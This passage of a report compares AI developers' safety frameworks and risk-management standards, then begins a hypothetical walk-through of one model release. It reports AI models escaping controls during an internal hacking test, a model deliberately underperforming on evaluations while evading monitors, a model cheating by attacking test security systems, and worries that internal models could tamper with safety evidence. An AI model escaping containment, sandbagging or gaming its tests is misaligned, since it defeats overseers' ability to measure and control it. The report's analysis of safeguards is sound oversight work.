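| Accountability | 12 | – |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | – |

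Six companies' frameworks had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Cohere's had only four, and it was the only one with no conditions for halting either deployment or development. Every company promised some kind of safeguards, oversight and updating, but fewer committed to stopping work or to testing in ways that avoid underestimating what a model can do.

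METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strong it was. For instance, it counted xAI as having thresholds, although xAI says it "may utilize" them. The count is therefore an upper limit on how much the companies have in common.

The most common threats were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Automated research is included because a model that speeds up AI development could bring about all the other dangers before anyone has prepared for them. G42 covered only cyberattacks and biological threats, and Meta covered only those and chemical threats. Cohere focused on more immediate problems such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

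Companies also express their thresholds differently. Magic and xAI rely heavily on benchmark scores, while most others describe an ability in words. Microsoft argues that verbal thresholds are more flexible while the science is still developing. Outsiders can check a score more easily, but a benchmark can stop being informative. Astra scored 100% when OpenAI ran it on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A company that had written the original benchmark into its framework would have had to amend the framework or rely on a test it no longer trusted.

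METR's comparison is partly out of date because it used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The biggest changes were to the conditions for halting.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 8 July 2026. It has four thresholds, and for each one Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the table, "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for its current stronger set of protections.

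| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons: significant help for people with basic technical training | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers, vetted access, bug bounties and security controls | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
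| Novel chemical or biological weapons: a substitute for scarce, world-leading experts | Extend these protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make a similar argument that also covers well-funded groups, with much stronger security |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: systems with enough access and skill to carry out serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
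| Automated research in key fields, assessed for now only in AI itself | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, and test alignment systematically | Make strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendations for known weapons and for misaligned AI, but doesn't guarantee it. On automated research, it expects to lead the industry but says it can't unilaterally make guarantees about the safety of AI that advanced. The industry recommendation for such research would require controls that even the company's chief executive couldn't get around.

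None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, though METR listed cyberattacks among the threats in Anthropic's 2025 version. At OpenAI, by contrast, the cyber threshold was the first to trigger the highest level of safeguards. Anthropic may still cover cyberattacks in its reports, since the four thresholds are only the minimum it has to discuss.

#### What a doubled rate of progress means

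Anthropic would consider the automated-research threshold crossed in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. In the second, the rate of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation.

Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these produce a gain of a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, developers make two normal years of progress in one year. Gains multiply from year to year, so the total gain is a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

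Doubling researchers' productivity would have a smaller effect. If it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would grow 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold. With computing power still growing 3-fold, the total gain would be 3 × 9 = 27, or a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81 by speeding up algorithmic progress alone, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth in one. Doubling productivity might not achieve even the 9-fold growth, because, as Anthropic points out, doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

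Anthropic added this distinction in April 2026 after readers found the original wording ambiguous. The company must also find it plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the speed-up, and that the trend would lead to still faster progress. Anthropic measures the speed-up against both the rate it would expect without major AI contributions and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without them.

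In July Anthropic specified that the threshold isn't crossed if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. But under this rule AI could do a large share of the research without crossing the threshold if something else, such as a shortage of chips, held progress back. If the shortage then ended, progress could speed up quickly, and Anthropic would have less time to put the extra protections in place.

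#### Roadmap, Risk Reports and outside review

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", not hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two, by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it.

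Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its public models and some internal ones. Each report must include the evidence on each threat, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic thinks its models are very risky, it has to say so, even if it believes its own contribution to the risk is small relative to that of other companies' models. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report also covers whether the company kept to its earlier descriptions. When a new public model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis without waiting for the next report.

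Anthropic can redact the public version but must disclose each redaction. At least 200 employees see the full text, so many people could notice a misleading redaction. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and roughly once a year an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures.

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a report's substance only when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the redactions are heavy enough to stop readers judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board consults on changes to the policy, can also request a review, and it approves the reviewers. Reviewers need relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. They can publish criticism of the company as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

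These conditions strongly support the reviewers' independence, but the review comes late. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have made their decision. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier and describes the arrangement as an experiment.

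### The rewrite of February 2026

Before version 3.0 of its framework took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 changed how Anthropic describes those safeguards and how firmly it commits to them.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework listed the controls required at each safety level. For future models, the company now asks for an argument that the risk is low, and specifies which attackers the argument must consider. It says that fixed lists proved "overly rigid". It had already replaced detailed safeguard requirements with broader outcomes in October 2024, and in March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance. Two weeks before rewriting the framework, it reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold for automated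 AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

A developer making an argued case can account for new evidence and new kinds of attack that a list of controls written two years earlier could not cover. But outsiders can more easily check whether a company has installed a listed control than whether its argument is "strong". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic mostly assesses its own arguments.

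More contentiously, Anthropic no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors do. It argues that total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, Anthropic says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

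This argument depends on what a pause would do. Pausing alone could make things worse if rivals would carry on and Anthropic would otherwise use its position to make AI safer. But a public pause by a leading company might also persuade governments to act or put pressure on rivals to stop. And if every company reasons as Anthropic does, none stops, even if all would prefer a general pause. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem and responds by advocating common rules and making some promises that depend on what competitors do.

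Anthropic makes three promises that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

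These promises don't cover the case that matters most in a race, when a less careful rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing then to reduce risk, but it doesn't promise to. Even the situations the promises do cover may be hard to recognise, since Anthropic admits it will often lack enough information about its competitors.

The rewrite therefore exposes Anthropic to the charge of breaking a promise. The old commitment was useful because it would apply when stopping was expensive, and Anthropic removed it before that situation arose. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, whose signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below their threshold. Anthropic could reconcile the two by basing its threshold on how much risk it adds to what others already create, but that would greatly weaken the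 Seoul promise.

In Anthropic's defence, it had always said that the policy would change, and it published the new version with its reasons. It also took on new duties for cases where comparisons with rivals play a major part in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report, and the company must set out what it knows about competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. Readers can now learn more about why Anthropic is taking a risk than they could under the old policy, but they no longer have the assurance that the company will stop if the risk is too high.

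### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI is rewriting its framework. On 18 August 2026, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the existing framework dated from 2023. But in November 2026 OpenAI was still using the existing categories and levels for new models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), it rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement.

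OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (last updated 15 April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of its three "Tracked Categories". A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI must protect it with appropriate security during development and sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment. A Critical model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. It also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

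The original Astra, which OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, was the first model to reach Critical in any category. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI based its decision on expert assessments as well as benchmarks. In one assessment, Astra built an attack that broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In another, it combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

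OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were sufficient against malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. In a test of jailbreaks seeking forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With production safeguards off, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI added classifiers and monitoring, limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities, and concluded that it could release the model.

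These results show improvement, but not how much would have been enough. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review on the LessWrong mirror site GreaterWrong, found the new structure more sensible than the old one. But the reviewer objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, and so aren't much of a commitment. In the Astra release, for example, an outsider can see the figure of 91.5% but can't tell from the framework whether 80% would have stopped the release.

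The tests may also become less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra respected safety limits better than its predecessor. Still, if a model hid its abilities, the company could judge it to be below a capability threshold that it had actually crossed.

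OpenAI also takes competitors' releases into account, and did so before Anthropic's rewrite. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 update left room for releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". Experts were divided on the update, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. Both companies have made some of their limits depend on what rivals do, and both now call for common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, offers a starting point for shared safety standards.

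### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of its framework, as excerpted by METR, defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. The company sets each level by tracing the main ways a model could lead to a particular harm, then identifying the minimum abilities the model would need.

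Google DeepMind's framework divides these levels into misuse, machine-learning research, and misalignment. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is not among OpenAI's tracked categories or Anthropic's four thresholds. Google DeepMind can therefore judge a model dangerous because of its influence on people, even if the model doesn't help with weapons or hacking.

Google DeepMind's first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also differs from the equivalent thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based on how much a model helps people with limited training. Google DeepMind considers whether that help would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm depends on how many people might try and how likely they are to succeed, as well as on what the model can do. Expected harm is closer to what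 matters, but a laboratory test can't measure it directly. Evaluators have to estimate it from "reference scenarios", and two careful teams could reach quite different answers.

### What the frameworks leave out

These frameworks deal only with severe harm. Most leave everyday problems, such as bias, pollution and poor pay for data workers, to other policies. Anthropic, for example, handles many ordinary harms through its usage policy and its research on social impacts. A company could follow its framework fully and still miss many of the minimum practices in the Partnership on AI's guidance.

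Anthropic has also changed its definition of "catastrophic". The 2023 policy gave figures for deaths and damage, while the 2026 version refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed several thousand people would have met the 2023 definition but might not meet the new one. Anthropic covers legal definitions in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal duties.

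#### Open weights

The frameworks mostly treat a model's weights as something to protect from theft. Anthropic's thresholds don't include separate rules for publishing weights. In its recommendations for the industry, however, Anthropic says that developers of models above its weapons thresholds should show that theft of the weights wouldn't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This would make publication very hard to justify, since it would give everyone the same access as a thief.

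Frameworks can leave a gap below their thresholds, where they may require no special safeguards. That is reasonable for a model the company runs itself, because it can add protections if the model turns out to be more capable than expected. It can't do this after publishing the weights, and users may later improve the model with further training or better tools. A sensible framework would therefore require a wider safety margin for an open release than for API access. The biological thresholds in METR's excerpts describe what a model can do and do not vary with how the company plans to release it.

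#### Models used inside the company

Early frameworks focused on release, but a model can do damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their controls during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of the model host Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that the model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI didn't plan to release. A rule that took effect only at release would not have covered it. OpenAI's strictest rules for development didn't yet apply either, because it hadn't rated any model as Critical at the time.

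OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, sets out different protections for each stage of a model's life: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it, because the company doesn't yet trust the model's alignment. Once employees start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code. Isolation then offers less protection, and the company depends more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards.

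Anthropic covers internal use mainly through its Risk Reports. These must include any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than models in earlier reports, and any that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human involvement. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Staff could therefore use such a model for weeks before the public learned of the risks. The next Risk Report must then explain how Anthropic decided to start using the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

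## General risk-management standards and the Berkeley profile

General risk-management standards prescribe only a procedure and let each organisation decide how much risk to accept, whereas developers' frameworks name particular dangers and, in most cases, the point at which the company would stop.

Map 1.5 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework reads, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Two companies can both satisfy it yet make opposite decisions about the same estimated risk. Suppose each estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance that releasing a model will lead to a severe accident. A company with a documented limit of 1 in 100 would release the model, while one with a documented limit of 1 in 10,000 would hold it back.

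This neutrality is practical because the framework, which NIST released in January 2023, is for organisations of every kind that design, develop or use AI. A limit strict enough for a laboratory training a frontier model would make little sense for a shop that uses AI software to forecast how much stock it needs.

Comparing risks requires a choice about how to weigh likelihood against severity. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion volume on generative AI, treats risk as a combination of the two. A 1-in-10 chance of harming 100 people and a 1-in-10,000 chance of harming 100,000 people both come to 10 people harmed on average. An organisation could follow the same procedure whether it treats these risks as equal or guards more heavily against the larger disaster.

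### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST splits risk management into four functions and divides those into 72 numbered subcategories. "Map 1.5" is the fifth subcategory in the first category of the Map function.

Govern covers an organisation's policies and the people responsible for them. It includes keeping an inventory of AI systems and planning how to retire them safely. Under Map, the organisation works out what a system is for, who will use it, which laws apply, and how likely and serious its effects could be.

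Under Measure, the organisation chooses tests for the most significant risks first and records any risk it can't or won't measure. It also evaluates the system on the qualities NIST associates with trustworthy AI, such as reliability, safety, security, transparency, privacy and fairness. Under Manage, it decides whether to go ahead with the system and how to respond to each important risk, which it can reduce, transfer to someone else, avoid or accept.

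NIST gives the example of a tool that summarises patient records and sometimes includes false information, which could lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. A hospital following the framework might make a senior doctor responsible for the tool (Govern), identify which patients an error would harm most (Map), have clinicians check a sample of summaries (Measure), and restrict the tool to routine cases (Manage). If the clinicians later found a new kind of error, the hospital would go back to mapping, because the functions apply throughout a system's life.

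### The two ISO standards

ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives similar guidance to organisations that already use ISO's general risk standard, ISO 31000. Organisations identify, analyse, evaluate and treat AI risks as they would other risks under ISO 31000, and again decide for themselves what is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues treat it as roughly equivalent to the NIST framework, so a developer can use their profile with either.

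Both of these documents offer guidance, but ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements. An organisation must run a management system for AI, with a policy, clear responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. An outside auditor can then certify the system, which gives customers some independent evidence that the procedures exist and that staff use them. The certificate covers only the management system and doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

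### Why foundation models needed profiles

General standards are easiest to apply to a system with one purpose. Under Manage 1.1, for example, an organisation decides whether a system achieves its intended purposes and whether to proceed. The provider of a foundation model can't list every purpose, because other companies will choose many of them after release. Barrett and colleagues point to an OECD method for classifying AI systems, in which the only example of a foundation model covers a single use of GPT-3.

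Foundation models can also have abilities their developers didn't predict, and a flaw in one can affect every product that relies on it. Barrett and colleagues therefore think it can be appropriate to assess these models in more depth, at more points in their life cycle and over longer time horizons than narrower systems.

### NIST's Generative AI Profile

NIST published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024, under an executive order that the US government rescinded the following January. The profile lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They include made-up answers, privacy leaks, harmful bias, environmental damage, hacking, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

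NIST suggests numbered actions for many of the framework's subcategories and tags each action with the risks it addresses. For instance, the seventh action under Govern 1.3 is to plan how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk.

NIST drew on a public working group that focused on governance, pre-release testing, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where content came from and how people have altered it). The actions reflect that focus. Under Measure 1.1, where Barrett and colleagues put red teaming for dangerous abilities, NIST's first three actions all concern provenance, and red teaming appears later in the list.

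NIST also limited the profile to risks that already had evidence, leaving out speculative ones from more advanced systems. This kept the list manageable but made it likely to become outdated. In 2024 NIST cited research in which language models gave little more help with planning a biological attack than a search engine does. By November 2026 OpenAI was rating its new models High for biology and chemistry.

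In that case NIST had at least listed the risk and recommended continued monitoring. But none of its 12 risks covers a model that hides its abilities from testers, a risk that Barrett and colleagues added to their profile in January 2025. OpenAI's tests of Astra have since shown that a model can do this when instructed to, so including less certain risks, as the Berkeley team did, has already proved useful.

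### The Berkeley profile's nine minimum steps

NIST wrote its profile for anyone who builds or uses generative AI. The Berkeley profile, by Barrett and colleagues, is mainly for developers of the largest models, including those who never plan to release them. Version 1.1, from January 2025, was its first annual update, according to *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* by CITRIS, the University of California research centre that helped produce the profile.

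The Berkeley profile reproduces many of NIST's suggested actions, adds its own, and sets nine steps as the minimum. The table shows where each step belongs in the NIST framework and whether NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests any actions under the same subcategories.

| Minimum step in the Berkeley profile | NIST subcategory | Actions in NIST's profile? |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the other steps at each go/no-go decision | Manage 1.1 | No |
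| Take responsibility for risks the organisation is able to handle | Govern 2.1 | Yes |
| Set limits that rule out unacceptable risks | Map 1.5 | No |
| Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and effects | Map 1.1 | Yes |
| Identify ways the model could cause significant, severe or catastrophic harm | Map 5.1 | Yes |
| Use red teams and adversarial testing | Measure 1.1 | Yes |
| Track important risks, even those nobody can yet measure | Measure 1.1 and 3.2 | Yes |
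| Apply controls throughout the model's life | Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 | Yes |
| Report risks to people inside and outside the organisation | Govern 4.2 | Yes |

NIST's profile has no actions under the two subcategories that deal most directly with how much risk is too much and whether to go ahead. It differs from the Berkeley profile here partly because NIST suggests related actions under Govern 1.3 instead, including minimum thresholds for approving a deployment. Barrett and colleagues accept that an organisation may set its limits there, but they make such limits part of the minimum they recommend, while NIST includes them in a long list of suggestions.

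In the step on tracking, Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers keep risks they can't quantify in a register, described in words, rather than drop them. They also suggest deciding in advance which events would prompt a new assessment, such as a safeguard that stops working, a near miss, or the arrival of much more powerful AI systems.

### Who is responsible for which risks

Under Govern 2.1, an organisation should take on a task if it has enough information, ability or opportunity to do something useful about the risk, or substantially more than others in the chain. The model provider therefore tests for dangerous abilities, which requires direct access to the model. A company that builds a medical application assesses the risks of that use and reports serious flaws and near misses to the provider. If the company fine-tunes the model substantially, it should also consider doing some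 testing for dangerous abilities itself, because fine-tuning can add abilities.

Barrett and colleagues extend a company's responsibility beyond what it already knows to include tasks it could develop the ability to do. A provider that could run a test but chooses not to is therefore still responsible for it. If responsibility depended only on what companies already knew, they would have an incentive to avoid finding out more.

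The rule is less helpful when several companies could act, because each may assume another is doing the work. The Partnership on AI's strategies for open models handle this better by specifying who leads and who supports.

Barrett and colleagues suggest three "lines of defence" within a company. The research team is the first line and reports to the chief executive. A risk-management team and an internal audit team form the second and third, and both report to the board or one of its committees. This structure lets the risk team warn the board about a dangerous release without going through an executive who wants to launch it.

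### Deciding when to stop

The main objection to a process standard is that a company can follow every step and still accept too much risk. It could appoint a risk officer, test its model thoroughly, record a high chance of disaster and release the model anyway.

NIST partly anticipated this. Its 2023 framework, in a passage Barrett and colleagues quote, recommends that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present. Work may resume once the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. But this advice isn't in the wording of Map 1.5 or Manage 1.1, so a company that used the subcategories as a checklist could miss it. Barrett and colleagues repeat the advice under both subcategories.

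Barrett and colleagues also add their own conditions. Under Map 1.5, a developer's limits should rule out any substantial probability of significant, severe or catastrophic outcomes that the developer hasn't adequately guarded against. The limits can be numbers, descriptions or both, and should reflect widely held views of what is unacceptable as well as the developer's own tolerance. For models that may have undiscovered abilities, they suggest leaving a safety margin between the worst plausible failure and the limit, as engineers do in other fields.

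Barrett and colleagues give one fairly concrete example. A developer should not build or deploy an AI agent that is capable enough to cause physical or psychological harm and has a substantial chance of misinterpreting what people want, if nobody can adequately prevent or detect this.

Under Manage 1.1, the developer checks the limits, along with the other minimum steps, at each major stage or investment. Barrett and colleagues consider this especially valuable before a new training run for a frontier model, when the developer can still apply lessons from the last one.

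These early checks also cover models that never reach customers, such as the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. A developer following the Berkeley profile would have to assess such a model during development, but might still fail to foresee an escape.

These conditions only partly answer the objection. If a company records a substantial chance of catastrophe, has no adequate safeguards and goes ahead, it has clearly departed from the profile. Most cases will be less clear, because the company decides what counts as "substantial" and "adequate".

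Capability thresholds in company frameworks are more specific than the Berkeley profile about what a model must be able to do before the company acts, but the profile covers more kinds of harm. Its list of possible severe harms includes damage to democratic processes, as well as discrimination that spreads because many systems share the same flaw.

The profile also makes it harder for a company to accept a risk without explaining why. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the developer record which safeguards it considered and the reasons for its choice, so an auditor could compare those reasons with the risk limits it had set. But the profile is voluntary, and a company can refuse an audit.

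In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that their guidance isn't enough by itself. They call for mandatory standards that include criteria for unacceptable risk, and for regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them. This is the right response to the objection, because a company that sets its own limit can also change it.

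### Scaling up and opening the weights

Under Manage 1.3 of the profile, a developer should increase the computing power it uses to train frontier models only in steps, for example of no more than threefold, and test for new abilities and failures after each one. Training a model with 100 times as much computing power as the current one would take five steps, because four threefold increases give a factor of only 81. Small steps give testers a better chance of noticing a dangerous ability while it is still weak.

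Computing power is an incomplete guide, however, because it leaves out gains in efficiency, which Anthropic's 2024 rule on effective compute included.

Barrett and colleagues also suggest preparing for an emergency shutdown. A developer that rents computing power could carry out large training runs in specific data centres and keep a direct line to the operator, who could shut down the hardware on request.

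The advice on open release under Manage 2.4 is cautious because a developer cannot shut down a model after publishing its weights. The developer should begin with a closed or restricted release that lasts long enough for problems to appear. It should publish the weights only if no substantial risks or harms have emerged and it has enough confidence in how it manages safety and misuse. Testing should be longest and most thorough for the most capable models.

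This advice applies to models above, at or near the frontier. Barrett and colleagues say a developer planning an open release can define the frontier by comparison with other open models, so the advice could cover a model that trails the best closed systems but would be the most capable one available to download. The same model might not count as frontier under the Partnership on AI's criteria, in which case its provider would not be advised to wait.

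Developers can't learn everything about an open release from a restricted one, because the provider's filters and account bans still limit misuse. A year of API access without incidents is therefore weak evidence that an open release would be safe, unless testers have also examined versions of the model without its safeguards.

Outsiders may also be unable to tell what a developer did at each stage. xAI released its Grok-1 model in stages before publishing the weights, but Barrett and colleagues didn't know what safety testing the company had done. Staged release is only useful if the developer looks for problems along the way and is prepared to keep the weights private if it finds them.

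### The 2026 profile for agents

In January 2025, Barrett and colleagues thought it was too early to give much practical guidance on agents. They noted that Anthropic still described Claude's computer use as experimental and error-prone. Besides the stop condition for agents, they urged caution and suggested giving AI systems only the access they need, for instance by denying permissions by default.

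The Berkeley centre published a separate profile for agents in February 2026. Five of its six authors had worked on version 1.1. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the 67-page document treats the older, model-centred approach as inadequate for systems that make independent decisions.

A model's abilities are only part of what makes an agent dangerous. One company might use a model to draft emails that a person checks, while another lets the same model send payments unsupervised. A developer that assessed only the model would miss the difference.

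### Trying the profile on existing models

In 2023, Barrett and colleagues applied version 1.0 to four models (GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2) to see how the guidance might work in practice. For each model, they rated how fully the developer had carried out each step as High, Medium or Low, or as Unclear if they found too little information. They did another test on newer models to accompany version 1.1.

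Barrett and colleagues say that the exercise helps show what the steps mean for real systems. The Unclear rating was a sensible addition, because a lack of public information doesn't prove that a developer lacks a safeguard. But the team relied entirely on public information, so a developer couldn't get credit for careful work it hadn't published.

They were also outsiders assessing finished models, while the profile is mainly for developers to use as they build. The exercise couldn't show whether the guidance would have changed a decision, such as whether to start a training run or delay a release. It also couldn't show that developers with higher ratings had safer models, because the ratings measured how fully developers had followed the steps, not how much risk remained.

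The choice of models may also have favoured the guidance. Barrett and colleagues based it partly on what leading developers such as OpenAI and DeepMind were already doing, and the test included models from OpenAI and Google, so some of the steps were likely to suit those developers' existing practices. In a stronger test, a developer would use the profile while building a model and give independent raters access to its internal records.

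## One model release followed through all three kinds of document

Suppose Larkfield, an invented company, trains a general-purpose agent called Heron, which can browse the web, write and run code, and make purchases. Larkfield's staff use Heron first, and then customers get access through an API. A year later, the company wants to publish the weights.

Larkfield tries to follow both the Partnership on AI's guidance and the Berkeley profile. Its developer framework is a copy of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with only the names changed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI hoped that other companies would adopt the policy's Risk Reports and Roadmaps, but worried that some would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A different framework would give different answers at some steps. OpenAI's, for example, has a threshold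 for hacking ability that Anthropic's lacks.

### Planning

Under the Partnership on AI's guidance, Larkfield writes a pre-systems card before research begins (guideline 4). It also forecasts what Heron will be able to do and starts development at a small scale (guideline 2). Both guidelines apply only to frontier models, and Heron counts as one because it acts directly in the world.

Larkfield could easily miss the pre-systems card, however. Its staff will use Heron first, so the company might select closed development as its current stage and use that checklist, which omits the card. The card would be on its list when it prepared the API launch, but research would have begun long before. Larkfield can avoid this by using the restricted-access checklist from the start, since it already plans to sell access.

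Under the Berkeley profile, Larkfield sets limits on unacceptable risk (Map 1.5) and formally decides whether to go ahead before it pays for a major training run (Manage 1.1), so it can drop Heron before the model exists. A pre-systems card describes the plan but doesn't require anyone to approve it, unless a regulator asks to review it.

Anthropic's policy contains little about models that don't exist yet. A Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development decisions (section 4), and the Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for the whole company.

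### Internal use

Larkfield's engineers now let Heron write code and run experiments overnight without supervision. The Partnership on AI's checklist for closed models doesn't include monitoring this use or reporting incidents. It includes disclosing red-teaming findings in line with the "guidance below on public reporting", but contains no such guidance. Larkfield could reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to tell the public that Heron exists.

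Anthropic asks for much more at this step. If Larkfield uses Heron for large-scale research without human involvement, its next Risk Report must cover the model (section 3.1). Anthropic is concerned that a model in wide use inside an AI company could influence how its successors are trained, or tamper with the evidence about their safety. For smaller-scale use, the duty applies only if Larkfield judges that Heron poses significantly greater risks than earlier models. The 30-day deadline starts only once it makes that judgement, so a slow assessment delays publication.

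This duty has already produced information that the public might not otherwise have had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that the company has no plans to release. It also disclosed that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's policy requires it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. The report came about four months after the gap closed, so it helped outsiders judge the company but couldn't have protected anyone while the gap was open.

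Under the Berkeley profile, Larkfield would treat internal use as another major stage and decide separately whether to proceed (Manage 1.1). The company would also need a way to disengage or shut down Heron if Heron behaved in unintended ways (Manage 2.4). That may be the most useful precaution in the three documents for an agent that runs unsupervised overnight.

### Evaluation and outside testing

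Suppose Larkfield's tests turn up two problems before the API launch. Heron gives significant help with a known biological weapon to people who have only an undergraduate science degree. It also ranks otherwise identical job applications lower when the applicant has a foreign name.

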